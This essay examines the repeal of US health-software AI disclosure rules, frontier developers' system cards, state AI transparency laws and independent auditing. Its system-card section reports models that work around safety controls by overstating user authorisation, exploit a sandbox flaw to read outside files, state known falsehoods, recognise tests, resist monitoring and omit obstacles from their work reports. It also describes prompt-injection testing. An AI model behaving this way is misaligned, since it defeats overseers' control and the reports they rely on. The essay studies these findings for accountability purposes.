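Under the proposal, certified software would still have to let hospitals switch on both kinds of tool, but it would have to supply predictive tools with fewer kinds of patient data. Vendors had complained that they had to support every item in a national data set, including the type of a patient's phone number, which a model is unlikely to need. ASTP/ONC proposed to keep items such as diagnoses, medicines, laboratory results and clinical notes. A hospital could therefore still rely on its record software to run a sepsis model, but it might not get a description of the model.

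Landi (2026) reports in *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements* that ONC "significantly scaled back" its HTI-5 proposal. ONC still went ahead with removing the AI disclosures, although a large majority of commenters opposed the removal, according to Nonalgorithmic.

### No evidence of a single reader

In its proposal, ONC wrote that hospitals had had access to the attributes since the beginning of 2025, but that it had no publicly available evidence that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had opened, recorded or changed one. It also had no public evidence that the disclosures had led anyone to test a model on local patients or remove a deficient one. ONC decided that it had been wrong in 2024 to assume hospitals would find the information valuable when choosing tools.

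Vendors had told the agency that most clinicians lacked the time or technical background to use the attributes while treating patients. This is plausible, since a nurse responding to a sepsis alert has to examine the patient, and a description of the training data will not help her do that.

But ONC's source for this claim is a letter from the vendors' trade association, the EHR Association, whose members had to pay for the disclosures. The letter is dated 16 April 2025, about 15 weeks after the deadline for adopting the requirement, when many hospitals would barely have installed the new screens. The vendors, who built the screens, could presumably have counted how often customers opened them, but the proposal cites no such counts.

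The lack of public evidence that anyone read the entries is also weak support for the claim that nobody did. Each hospital decided who could see them, and no one had to report reading them. A purchasing committee that rejected a tool after reading its entries would have had little reason to say so publicly.

A year without public evidence that anyone read the disclosures means little if reading them rarely leaves such evidence. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that hospital committees use the forms and, if they do, only a 10% chance that anyone will publish evidence of it within a year. After a year without such evidence, the observer should lower the 50% estimate to about 47%. A survey of a few hundred hospitals that found no readers would have justified a much larger change.

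ONC could have run such a survey or required usage figures from vendors, as it had for certain other functions.

### The readers ONC did not look for

Nonalgorithmic reports that some commenters thought ONC was looking at the wrong people, because the real readers of the disclosures were the hospital teams responsible for governance, purchasing and safety. These teams can read a form before a tool goes live and return to it later to compare the tool's results with the vendor's promises. A form used this way could affect thousands of patients even if none of their doctors opened it.

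This fits the design of the 2024 rule, which let a hospital limit access to a few administrators, though ONC made the intent less clear by also encouraging clinicians to ask for the attributes. In the final rule, ONC acknowledged that transparency was valuable, according to Nonalgorithmic, but still relied on the finding that clinicians rarely opened the forms during care.

The best evidence that hospitals wanted the information is a comment on the proposal, signed by California's attorney general, Rob Bonta (California Department of Justice, 2026). His office began an inquiry in August 2022 into how hospitals address racial and ethnic disparities when they use commercial decision tools. Many hospitals said they relied on the vendor's assurance that a tool was ethical and unbiased. They generally knew little about how vendors had built their models, and said that vendors withheld important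 facts as proprietary. Some had removed race from their data but did not report checking whether the change reduced bias.

Bonta presented these answers as a rebuttal of ONC, but they show only that hospitals lacked the kind of information the form was supposed to contain. The inquiry began more than two years before the disclosure deadline. His letter does not give the number of hospitals or describe any that changed a decision because of a source attribute.

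Bonta also cites the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a group of health systems, technology companies and others that has written its own model card. About 90% of the more than 150 members who answered a March 2025 CHAI survey rated transparency as important. People who join a coalition on responsible health AI are likely to give that answer, and they may consider information important without reading it.

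*Appendix C — ONC HTI-1*, from a self-published guide to governing clinical AI, gives more direct evidence of use. It describes a checklist for new clinical AI tools that includes the source attributes as a required item. It also says that the rule had led several academic medical centres to adopt model cards as the format for their records. The evidence is weak, since a checklist describes what a committee should do and doesn't show that any committee did it. The guide also tells hospitals that they must supply the 31 attributes for models they build themselves, which ONC did not require.

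The evidence suggests that some governance teams wanted the disclosures and a few may have used them. It does not show that the disclosures changed which tools hospitals bought, and the 2024 rule included no plan for checking whether they did.

### The $3 billion forecast

When ONC adopted the disclosure rule, it had to estimate the rule's costs and benefits. It used two examples to estimate the benefits, sepsis detection and hospital admissions that good outpatient care might have prevented. For sepsis, it forecast savings of up to $3 billion over ten years, reasoning that better-informed hospitals would use models that caught more cases.

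In the proposal to repeal the rule, ONC wrote that these benefits were "not being realized". It had found no published research showing that the attributes had improved how hospitals evaluated or used AI.

The forecast was probably too high from the start. For disclosure to save money in this way, a hospital had to read the forms, find a better model, switch to it and treat patients sooner. Many hospitals get their sepsis model with their record system and cannot easily switch. The forms also did little to help hospitals find a better model, because they were not public and did not have to state how many sepsis cases an alert caught.

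However, one year without published results cannot show that a ten-year forecast has failed. A hospital that read a form in early 2025 might have spent the rest of the year testing alternatives, and researchers would need more time to measure any effect on patients.

The highest sepsis forecast, $3 billion over ten years, averages $300 million a year. ONC expects HTI-5 as a whole to save $108.1 million a year, and repealing the AI disclosures accounts for only part of that. If the disclosures had achieved 36% of the forecast, they would have been worth about as much as all of HTI-5's expected savings. They may have achieved far less, but ONC dropped its old estimate without replacing it with a measured one.

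### The vendors' case

Vendors had a stronger argument about competition. The rule applied to companies that certified their software but not to others that sold hospitals similar AI. In the letter ONC quotes, the EHR Association called this "simply unacceptable".

Suppose an EHR vendor and a start-up both offer a hospital a sepsis model, and only the EHR vendor has to fill in the form. If the EHR vendor admits that its model was less accurate at outside hospitals, the start-up's sales staff can quote that while disclosing nothing about their own model. The EHR vendor then has a commercial reason to write as little as the rule allows.

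The same duties applied to low-risk tools, such as those that route patients' messages, and to sepsis alerts. For a small company, documenting and reviewing each tool could take time away from improving it. ONC argues in the ASTP/ONC final rule that lower barriers to entry will bring more competitors into the certified market and give hospitals more choice.

Vendors could add that this effort gave hospitals little reliable information, since nobody had to check the entries. A form required by the government might even make a committee more confident in a tool than the evidence justified. On this view, a hospital would do better to ask the vendor a few specific questions than to rely on a standard form.

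These arguments show that the rule was uneven and poorly enforced, but not all of them support repeal. ONC could have exempted low-risk tools, cut the number of fields or required proof for the most important ones. Bonta urged the agency to revise the requirement if hospitals found the forms hard to use. He also rejected the argument that, because other companies escaped ONC's standards, the agency should lower them for certified software.

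Extending the requirement to every vendor would have removed the competitive disadvantage, but ONC had little power to do that. In the repeal proposal, it acknowledged that its limited authority prevented it from treating similar technologies alike. Unless Congress expanded that authority, ONC could put vendors under equal rules only by removing the requirement.

The remaining argument about burden is hard to assess. Vendors told ONC that the requirements were costly and held back innovation, but the proposal does not name a tool that a company delayed or abandoned because of them. Bonta predicted the opposite, that model cards would speed up innovation by making test results easier to share and AI easier to trust, but he did not give an example either.

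The EHR Association (2026) welcomed the final rule and said ONC had adopted a number of its recommendations. Its statement, which it issued while still studying the rule, does not mention the AI disclosures.

### A change of federal policy

ONC's reasons also reflect a change of government. When it adopted the disclosures, the agency cited two executive orders by President Biden, one on racial equity and one on the safe development of AI. President Trump revoked both on 20 January 2025. Three days later he ordered agencies to review what they had done under the AI order and to suspend, revise or rescind anything that conflicted with a policy of American AI "dominance".

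ONC points out that it proposed the disclosures more than six months before Biden signed his AI order. It still treated the disclosures and the order as part of the same policy because they shared many aims.

Bonta argued that a presidential order does not justify a repeal by itself, because an agency must still give adequate reasons. He cited court decisions under the Administrative Procedure Act, the law on how federal agencies make rules. If he is right, the legal case for the repeal depends on the arguments about use, benefits and burden, for which ONC's evidence is thin.

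### Whether hospitals can do the work themselves

With the disclosures gone, hospitals are left to do more of the evaluation themselves. *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues, 2025) uses a 2023 American Hospital Association survey to measure how many already did. In the survey, 65% of hospitals reported using predictive models. Of those hospitals, 79% used models from their EHR vendor, 61% had evaluated models for accuracy on their own data, and 44% had evaluated them for bias.

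Hospitals were more likely to run these checks if they had high operating margins, belonged to a larger health system or built models of their own. A poorer independent hospital is therefore more likely to depend on the vendor's claims. The answers are self-reported, and one hospital might count a quick look at a few alerts as an evaluation while another might not. They also date from before the disclosure deadline, so they cannot show whether the forms encouraged or replaced local testing.

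The 79% figure weakens the complaint about uneven treatment. The rule left out many companies, but it covered the type of supplier that most hospitals using predictive models relied on.

Small hospitals also have too few cases to measure an alert's accuracy precisely, however carefully they test it. Suppose a hospital admits 1,500 adults a year and 60 of them develop sepsis. If an alert catches 36, its measured sensitivity is 60%, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 47% to 71%. If six of the 60 belong to a minority group and the alert catches four, the plausible range for that group is from about 30% to 90%. The hospital would need many years of data to tell whether the alert worked less well for that group.

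A vendor that can pool results from dozens of customers could answer the question much sooner. Only the vendor can describe the original training data, and a hospital cannot recover that information by testing the finished model.

### What can replace the rule

Hospitals can still get some of the same information in other ways, but none covers everything the rule did.

| Alternative | What a hospital can gain | What it leaves out |
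|---|---|---|
| Purchase contract | Any facts or inspection rights that the vendor accepts | Hospitals with little bargaining power |
| Federal nondiscrimination rule | A legal reason to ask about bias | General accuracy; the hospital carries the duty |
| Voluntary model card | A common form for comparing tools | Vendors that decline to fill it in |
| FDA review | An outside review of the evidence | Tools that are exempt from device rules |
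| State consumer protection law | Possible action against false claims | Facts that the vendor never states |

Nonalgorithmic recommends that hospitals write the 31 attributes into their purchase agreements and ask for them again whenever the vendor updates a model. Suppose the vendor of the invented Harbour Sepsis Score retrains its model in March 2027. The old rule would have required the vendor to revise its entries. After the repeal, a hospital will have a right to the new figures only if its contract provides for them.

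A contract can also require more than the rule did. A hospital could require the vendor to report specificity, open its test records to an independent reviewer, and take the tool back without charge if it performs badly on local patients. A large health system might get such terms, but a small rural hospital is less likely to, and it has fewer staff who would know what to ask for.

The nondiscrimination rule under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act requires health care providers to make reasonable efforts to identify decision support tools that use inputs measuring race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability. ONC cited this rule and FDA oversight as reasons certification did not need to cover the safety of algorithms. But a hospital needs to know a model's inputs to comply, and the source attributes had been one place to find them. Bonta argued that the repeal would therefore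 make compliance much harder.

A provider that identifies tools by their inputs, as the duty requires, can also miss a biased one. Bonta cites a 2019 study in *Science* by Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues, which examined a widely used algorithm that selected patients for extra care. The algorithm used health care costs as a measure of medical need. Black patients often had less access to care and so cost less than equally ill white patients, so the algorithm underestimated their needs. The provider's general duty not to discriminate still applies in such cases, but a search for models that use race as an input would not find the problem. A form stating that the model predicted costs would at least have given an attentive reader a clue.

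FDA oversight leaves another gap because the law exempts many predictive tools from device review. Nonalgorithmic points out that the nondiscrimination rule is the only federal minimum left for those tools. Neither FDA oversight nor the nondiscrimination rule requires a vendor to tell hospitals how accurate an exempt tool is.

According to Bonta, 36 health systems, including Kaiser Permanente and UMass Memorial, have already used CHAI's voluntary model card. Hospitals could require the card for any tool they buy, including tools from start-ups that the federal rule never covered. If enough large buyers did so, vendors would have a reason to fill it in for everyone. But a vendor with a poor result can decline to take part, and CHAI cannot fine it for leaving something out.

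State law can punish some false statements. In 2024 the Texas attorney general reached a settlement with a health care AI company over claims it had made to hospitals about its product. Cases like that depend on a vendor making a claim specific enough to be false, as vendors did when they filled in the required accuracy field. A prosecutor would find it much harder to bring a case over a brochure that calls a product "trusted".

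Hospitals can also keep better records of what happens after they install a tool. Nonalgorithmic suggests recording which alerts staff override, which outputs they reverse and how long each review takes. In Texas, reviewers in Medicare's WISeR pilot raised the approval rate from the AI's 62% to 84%, a difference we know about only because someone kept a record. Local tests for bias are very uncertain because each hospital has few cases, and hospitals could get around this by pooling their records.

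Vendors can leave the existing forms in their software, and some may because customers ask for them or because removing the screens would cost money. After 28 December, however, vendors will have no federal duty to update the entries. A hospital may then find a form from 2025 attached to a model that the vendor has since retrained, with no warning that the form's accuracy figures are out of date.

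## What frontier developers publish about their own models

Frontier developers now disclose more about their models, while the federal disclosure duty for health software is ending. They began publishing safety documents voluntarily, and since January 2026 a California law has required the largest developers to publish some of these documents. The documents contain far more test results than EHR vendors' public summaries, but developers still write them themselves, and hardly anyone is required to check them.

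### Frameworks, system cards and risk reports

A safety framework sets out a developer's rules for when a model needs extra safeguards before release and when it is too risky to release at all. It lists dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, sets a threshold for each, and describes the safeguards a model needs once it crosses one. Anthropic's framework is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework.

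A developer may still release a model that crosses a threshold. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the company's first model to reach "Critical", the highest level, for cybersecurity. With suitable tools, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person directing each step. OpenAI released it in September after adding safeguards, including monitoring for misbehaviour whenever the model uses tools.

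A developer states in its system cards which thresholds it thinks each new model has crossed. OpenAI's *Deployment safety*, a running list of these documents, also includes cards for image generators and addenda for minor updates. A risk report covers all of a company's models and explains how the company's safeguards work together. Anthropic published its latest risk report in August 2026, describing its position as of 15 July, and redacted parts of the public version.

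Anthropic also reports on people who misuse its models after release. *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience* (Allison-Hope and Wallace, 2026) cites one case from September, a surveillance system that monitored about 25 million SIM cards in Mali.

### Inside one system card

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two names for the same model, is more than 200 pages long. Anyone can use Fable, which blocks risky requests in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos has looser safeguards, and only vetted individuals and organisations can use it directly. Anthropic released a successor in November. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, one of a series of long reviews of system cards, Mowshowitz (2026) found no meaningful change in how the company described its training.

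The section on biological and chemical weapons illustrates how Anthropic reaches its ratings. A model crosses the first threshold if it could significantly help someone with a basic technical education to make and use a known weapon. It crosses the second if it could replace the rare experts whom a well-funded team would need to design a new one. Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as having crossed the first threshold but not the second.

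Specialists in biological and chemical defence tried to plan attacks with the model's help, then rated that help from 0 to 4. The biologists' median rating was 2, which indicates that the model saved an expert meaningful time. Two of the chemists thought the model was comparable to a knowledgeable expert, while a third gave it 0.

In another exercise, five biologists, each working with a specialist in language models, had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from an engineered disease. The two teams that included plant disease specialists scored slightly higher overall, but the graders could not reliably tell their plans from the others. The best team without a plant disease specialist beat one of those two teams on every measure.

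The second threshold is about replacing scarce experts, so that last result could be evidence that the model is close to it. Anthropic concluded otherwise because the model had few original ideas, showed poor strategic judgement and made mistakes that only experts would catch. That is a reasonable reading of mixed evidence from a handful of people, but another reader could disagree. Mowshowitz agreed with the same decision about version 5.2, but wanted to know what result would have changed it.

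Mowshowitz disputed another rating for version 5.2, on whether AI has greatly accelerated Anthropic's own research. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic had said it was not seeing AI cause a sustained doubling in the pace of its AI progress. Mowshowitz cites an estimate by METR, which evaluates AI models, that research inside the company was going about 1.9 times as fast, and possibly up to three times. Because that estimate is so close to two, the rating depends heavily on how Anthropic measures acceleration.

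The card also includes results that don't help to sell the model:

- it responded badly to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models
- it more often went along with instructions to state something it knew to be false, if it judged the harm to be low
- in rare cases during internal use, it worked around safety controls, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised
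- during an outside partner's tests, it exploited a flaw in its sandbox, a sealed-off test environment, to read files outside it.

Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, where a model acts against its developer's intentions, from "very low" to "low".

The developer wrote much less about how it built the model. The training data was "a proprietary mix" of public web pages, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models. The card names the company's web crawler and explains which pages the crawler avoids, but readers can't work out from this what share of the data came from each source. *Behold Mythos!*, an article about the earlier Mythos 5, lists the model's size, architecture, training data and training methods as undisclosed.

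### Which claims an outsider could repeat

Anthropic ran most of the tests itself. Outside evaluators tested several versions of the model, and the company says it used their findings in deciding whether to release it. Someone without access to those versions could repeat only part of the testing.

| Claim about Mythos 5.1 or Fable 5.1 | What an outsider would need to check it |
|---|---|
| Scores on public benchmarks | Access to the model, the questions and Anthropic's settings |
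| Biologists' median rating of 2 out of 4 | A version that does not refuse harmful requests, and willing specialists |
| Worked around controls in fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses | Anthropic's internal logs |
| Has not doubled the pace of Anthropic's progress | The company's research records over time |
| Training data came from a "proprietary mix" | The data |

Readers cannot check the 0.01% rate or easily interpret it. It allows up to 100 cases per million responses, so the number of incidents depends on how much Anthropic's staff use the model. Anthropic can count only the cases that its monitoring caught.

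OpenAI's main safety benchmarks for GPT-6 Astra are hard for outsiders to repeat because they rely on private user data. The company built them around real user conversations in which its existing models had responded poorly. This makes the tests more realistic and demanding than invented questions would, and OpenAI warns that the error rates are not typical of everyday use.

Readers cannot easily track progress from one system card to the next. OpenAI says its policies, graders and datasets change, so scores from earlier cards are generally not comparable with new ones. The company reruns some older models for comparison, so it also produces the baseline readers use to judge improvement.

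Readers can check a few claims with almost no trust in the developer. Anthropic announced in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that its model had written a computer-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. Anyone with the proof can run the checking software, whoever wrote the proof. But they would have to trust Anthropic about the 30 hours, and about its claim on the same page that the model had helped engineers complete "otherwise-infeasible" software migrations.

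### What California and New York require

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its main duties fall on "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million.

| Duty of a large developer | Who receives the information | Must anyone verify it? |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework and review it every year | The public | No |
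| Publish a transparency report with each new frontier model | The public | No |
| Report critical safety incidents within 15 days | The state's Office of Emergency Services | No, though the office reads the reports |
| Summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months | The same office | No |

The framework must cover topics such as how the developer protects unreleased models. In the transparency report, the developer summarizes its risk assessment and describes the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A developer that used no outside evaluators can comply by saying so, much as an EHR vendor could mark its outside test results "not available".

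Developers have 15 days from discovering an incident to report it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have only 24 hours (McGuireWoods, 2025). ZwillGen, another law firm, describes a critical incident as model behaviour that causes or materially risks death, serious injury or loss of control over the system. The developer first judges whether an event is that serious. From 2027, the state will publish yearly incident summaries that don't name the companies.

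The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. Under California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, a large developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation. It can also be fined for failing to follow its own framework, so a voluntary promise becomes enforceable once the developer includes it in the framework. Only the attorney general can sue, and National Law Review notes that private individuals cannot.

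Suppose a developer writes that its new model is below a danger threshold but leaves out an internal test that found the opposite. The attorney general could sue for a misleading statement, but would first have to learn about the test, most likely from an employee. SB 53 therefore prohibits retaliation against covered employees who report dangers or violations, and requires large developers to run an anonymous reporting channel. A whistleblower who wins in court can also recover legal fees, according to National Law Review.

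Requiring companies to follow their own frameworks also has a drawback, because vague commitments are harder to break than precise ones. In February 2026, Fortune reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of breaking the new law by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required for models with high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI denied this, saying that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the company had intended those safeguards only for models that could also work on their own for long periods. A regulator would have to decide what OpenAI had meant the framework to require.

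Outsiders may not know whether a model is covered, because the legal threshold depends on how much computing power was used in training, and developers do not usually publish that figure. Ritchie (2026) argues in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent* that companies already know the figure and could release it immediately.

An earlier, stricter California bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2026, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. According to the California Legislature's summary, the attorney general could have demanded the auditor's unredacted report, and developers would have had to keep a copy for five years after they stopped offering the model. Under SB 53, the attorney general can punish false statements, but the law doesn't require anyone to check for them routinely.

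New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Paypers, a trade publication, reported in November 2026 that developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. Fines for a first violation can reach $1 million. New York does not require an independent audit of these documents. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, Illinois passed the first state law requiring such audits, which start in 2028.

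### How much the companies leave out

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) is the broadest measure of how completely developers report on their models. It scores 13 companies on 100 questions about how they build, test and distribute a leading model and what happens once people use it. A company gets one point for each fact it discloses in enough detail.

The average disclosure score in 2025 was about 40 out of 100. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were in the middle. Companies disclosed least about training data, training compute, and the use and effects of their models after release. Monitoring after installation was likewise the least documented subject in the evidence about medical AI tools.

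The average score has moved up and down over the three editions. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) reports that it rose from 37 in October 2023 to 58 six months later. Part of the rise came from a change in method. The researchers searched for public information for the first edition, but for the second they asked companies to submit reports, and many companies disclosed facts they had not published before.

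The drop to about 40 does not prove that companies became more secretive. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's website, reports that the team added questions, made several others stricter, and scored Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI for the first time. Two of those four companies had the lowest scores. Measuring a change in transparency would require scoring the same companies on the same questions.

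Seven companies, including Google, Meta and OpenAI, each submitted a report on their own model for Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025). The researchers wrote the reports for the other six, including Anthropic and xAI. A company that writes its own report can point to an obscure document that researchers might miss, so companies that didn't submit one may score slightly too low. The models in that edition, such as OpenAI's o3 and Claude 4, are several generations old.

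Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) examined how 13 organisations publicly documented the effects of their models after release, and found uneven progress. The non-profit also warned that voluntary commitments and new laws increasingly direct information privately to governments and other companies. California's incident reports and quarterly risk summaries are examples of this.

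*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on how well they had kept eight commitments they made in 2023. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was just over half. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model. The study used public evidence, so a company with excellent but undisclosed security would also have scored zero.

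Iowa Public Radio's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) reported in July on an outside review that found leading companies had quietly backed away from some of their safety protocols. SB 53 makes such changes easier to notice because it requires large developers to publish and explain any material change to their frameworks within 30 days, but it does not stop them from lowering their own standards.

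Some system cards have come late or not at all. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published a model card about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April without a system card, telling TechCrunch that the model didn't need one because it was not a frontier model. xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025 and published a card in August. Until the Google and xAI cards appeared, people were using the models without the document meant to help them judge the risks. SB 53 now requires the developers it covers to publish a transparency report by the time they release a new frontier model, so a similar delay could break the law.

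### How one model gets two true scores

In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 with a set-up adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one (Mowshowitz, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, 2026). The test puts a model in unfamiliar game-like environments and leaves it to work out the rules. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, verified both scores.

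A set-up includes the software around the model, which can control what the model sees, how it keeps notes and which tools it can use. An adapted set-up is a fair way to find out what a model can do under favourable conditions, but a buyer comparing models needs results from the standard one. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% with the standard set-up, according to Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026). Someone who compared that with the 100% OpenAI's model scored with an adapted set-up would conclude that OpenAI's model was well ahead, but under equal conditions it was nearly nine points behind.

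The same problem affects earlier models. The opening of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of the September model, gives a score of 99.9% on this test without describing the set-up.

Smaller changes can also reverse a ranking. Anthropic recently updated its version of a virology test to give newer models more time to reason. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.59 on the old version and 0.55 on the new one, while Mythos 5 scored 0.56 and then 0.59. Anthropic published both sets of scores and does not consider the differences meaningful. Both models scored far above the human experts' average of 0.22. A company that wanted to show progress from one model to the other could have published only the new scores.

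Test conditions can make a model look worse as well. OpenAI ran many of its safety tests on GPT-6 Astra without the filters that protect ordinary users. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 handled harmful requests better on the company's website, where it receives additional safety instructions. A company that builds a product on either model with different instructions could get different results.

OpenAI's tests of hidden instructions may overstate how well its model resists real attacks. In these attacks, someone plants a command in a web page or document for the model to obey. The share of attacks the model resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, so about 21 in 10,000 now succeed instead of 377. But OpenAI used the same automated attacker, GPT-Red, to train and test the model, and real attackers may try less familiar methods. OpenAI's separate tests of whether the model can be persuaded to give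 harmful answers are a better check, because half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used in training.

Some developers have published results for a different model from the one they released. In April 2025 Meta advertised second place for Llama 4 Maverick on LMArena, a site where users vote for the better of two answers. Meta earned that rank with an experimental version tuned for conversation, which customers could not download. Its announcement mentioned the experimental version, but LMArena said Meta should have made the difference clearer. The released version ranked around 32nd when LMArena tested it.

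More often, the published corrections concern ordinary mistakes. OpenAI revised GPT-6 Astra's scores on HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, 19 days after publishing the model's card, because it had configured the test incorrectly. The change log does not give the size of the error. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 gave the wrong effort setting for the model's best result in one test, and the company corrected it two days later. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview attributed a quotation from an older model to the new one, and staff removed the quotation the next day.

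The developers deserve credit for disclosing these corrections, since many companies would have replaced the document without noting the change. The corrections also show that errors get through internal review at companies with large technical staffs.

Even a correctly run test may not predict how a model behaves in use, because some models can recognise that they are being tested. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) highlights a finding in OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this than GPT-6 Astra. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, users may see worse behaviour than its score suggests, even if the developer reported that score truthfully. A sepsis model cannot recognise a test, so researchers can run it on a hospital's old records and expect the same scores as it would calculate on the ward.

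### The developers' case

Developers can reasonably argue that nobody else could have written most of these documents, because only they can test a model before release, compare versions from different stages of training, and study a version that does not refuse dangerous requests. An outsider who starts testing on release day will learn about a serious danger only after the public has access.

Frontier developers also publish unfavorable results about their own models. OpenAI stated prominently that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor because the model had more control over the written reasoning that OpenAI's monitors examine. OpenAI also reported that GPT-6.2 models were more likely to leave out known obstacles when describing their work. Mowshowitz, often a harsh critic, credited OpenAI for admitting that GPT-6.2 Astra had crossed a threshold for AI that can improve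 AI.

A developer's admissions of faults in its own model card are more credible than its praise because they can drive away customers or invite regulation. They are good evidence that the developer did not write the card purely as advertising, but they are little help in judging whether it left out something worse, since a company can admit several moderate faults and omit a serious one.

Frontier developers also compare well with other industries, at least with health software. Epic's public summary of its risk practices contained no performance figures for any of its models, while Anthropic published more than 200 pages about one. But length can make a document harder to use. Allison-Hope and Wallace argue that companies should first decide who a disclosure is for and what decision it should inform. They have an interest in the subject, since Wallace works for Partnership on AI, which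 publishes its own disclosure recommendations, and Allison-Hope is a consultant to it. Their point is still a good one, because a hospital that wants to use a model to summarise patients' notes needs the model's error rate on that task and would have little use for most of a chapter on cyberattacks.

Frontier developers have a stronger justification for secrecy than EHR vendors did. A precise description of how a filter detects questions about biological weapons could help someone get around it, and details of how a company stores its model weights could help someone steal them. SB 53 allows developers to redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They have to describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted versions for five years.

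Security does not explain every omission. Knowing how much computing power was used in training would not help anyone get around a filter, although competitors could learn from it how efficiently a company works. Ritchie contrasts this omission with recent statements by the heads of the two leading companies. OpenAI's Sam Altman said he wanted the company to be "extremely transparent", and Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote that "the public deserves to know what is going on".

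A developer can show an outside reviewer the full version of material that is too sensitive to publish. Anthropic did this with METR. After the review, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence had suggested.

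## Who checks frontier AI from outside and what they find

A company can influence an outside check of its product by choosing the checker, paying for the work, limiting what the checker sees, or deciding what the checker may publish. The less a company does of these, the more independent the check is. EHR vendors chose and paid the bodies that certified their software, but the fraud settlements do not show how much difference this made. Economists have measured the effect of a similar arrangement on factories in India.

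### An experiment with pollution auditors

Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit. Each factory picks and pays a private firm, which visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the factory's air and water, and reports the results to the state regulator.

Gujarat had rules against abuse in its pollution audits of factories. The regulator could decertify an audit firm that filed false reports, audit teams needed degrees in engineering, chemistry and biology, and no firm could audit the same factory more than three years in a row. But *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, although a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost about 40,000.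 At that price, many auditors were presumably not taking all the readings they reported.

The researchers worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment with 473 factories. They put about half of them, chosen at random, under a different system:

- the researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random
- a central fund paid every auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work
- engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings
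- in the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading below the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below it, perhaps because a very clean result would have looked suspicious. The new system reduced the rate of false reports by 80%, to about 6%. Average factory emissions then fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly at the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties if an auditor reported them truthfully.

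Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more honestly when the factory was not paying them. Stricter entry requirements for auditors would therefore probably have achieved little, because the auditors already knew how to measure pollution.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they could not say how much each one contributed. They argue that the parts depend on each other. For example, random assignment does little good if the fee is too low to pay for the measurements, and re-checks are a weak deterrent if factories can still reward a lenient auditor with more work.

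Pollution is also easier to check than most claims about AI. The colleges could take a second sample from the same pipe, typically ten days after the first, and use the same method. Nobody has an agreed method for measuring whether an AI model might deceive its developer. The experiment is good evidence about auditors' incentives, but auditors with better incentives would still need such a method.

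### What each kind of access can establish

Even an honest checker can reach only the conclusions that its access allows. In June 2026, before Claude Mythos 5 was released, METR (2026) tested it through an API, a connection that lets software send prompts to a model. The model attempted 38 of METR's hardest software tasks and completed some that no public model had completed in METR's earlier tests.

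METR's tests established only a minimum level of ability for the model, because METR did not have enough harder tasks to find where it would fail. To judge whether the model could automate long research projects, METR also had to rely on trends from earlier models and a small amount of information from Anthropic. It concluded that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate projects lasting several weeks.

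Tests through an API also show nothing about the company itself, such as how widely its staff use the model or whether anyone follows up when a monitoring system raises an alarm. Checkers need other kinds of access to learn these things.

| What the company provides | What a checker can establish | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
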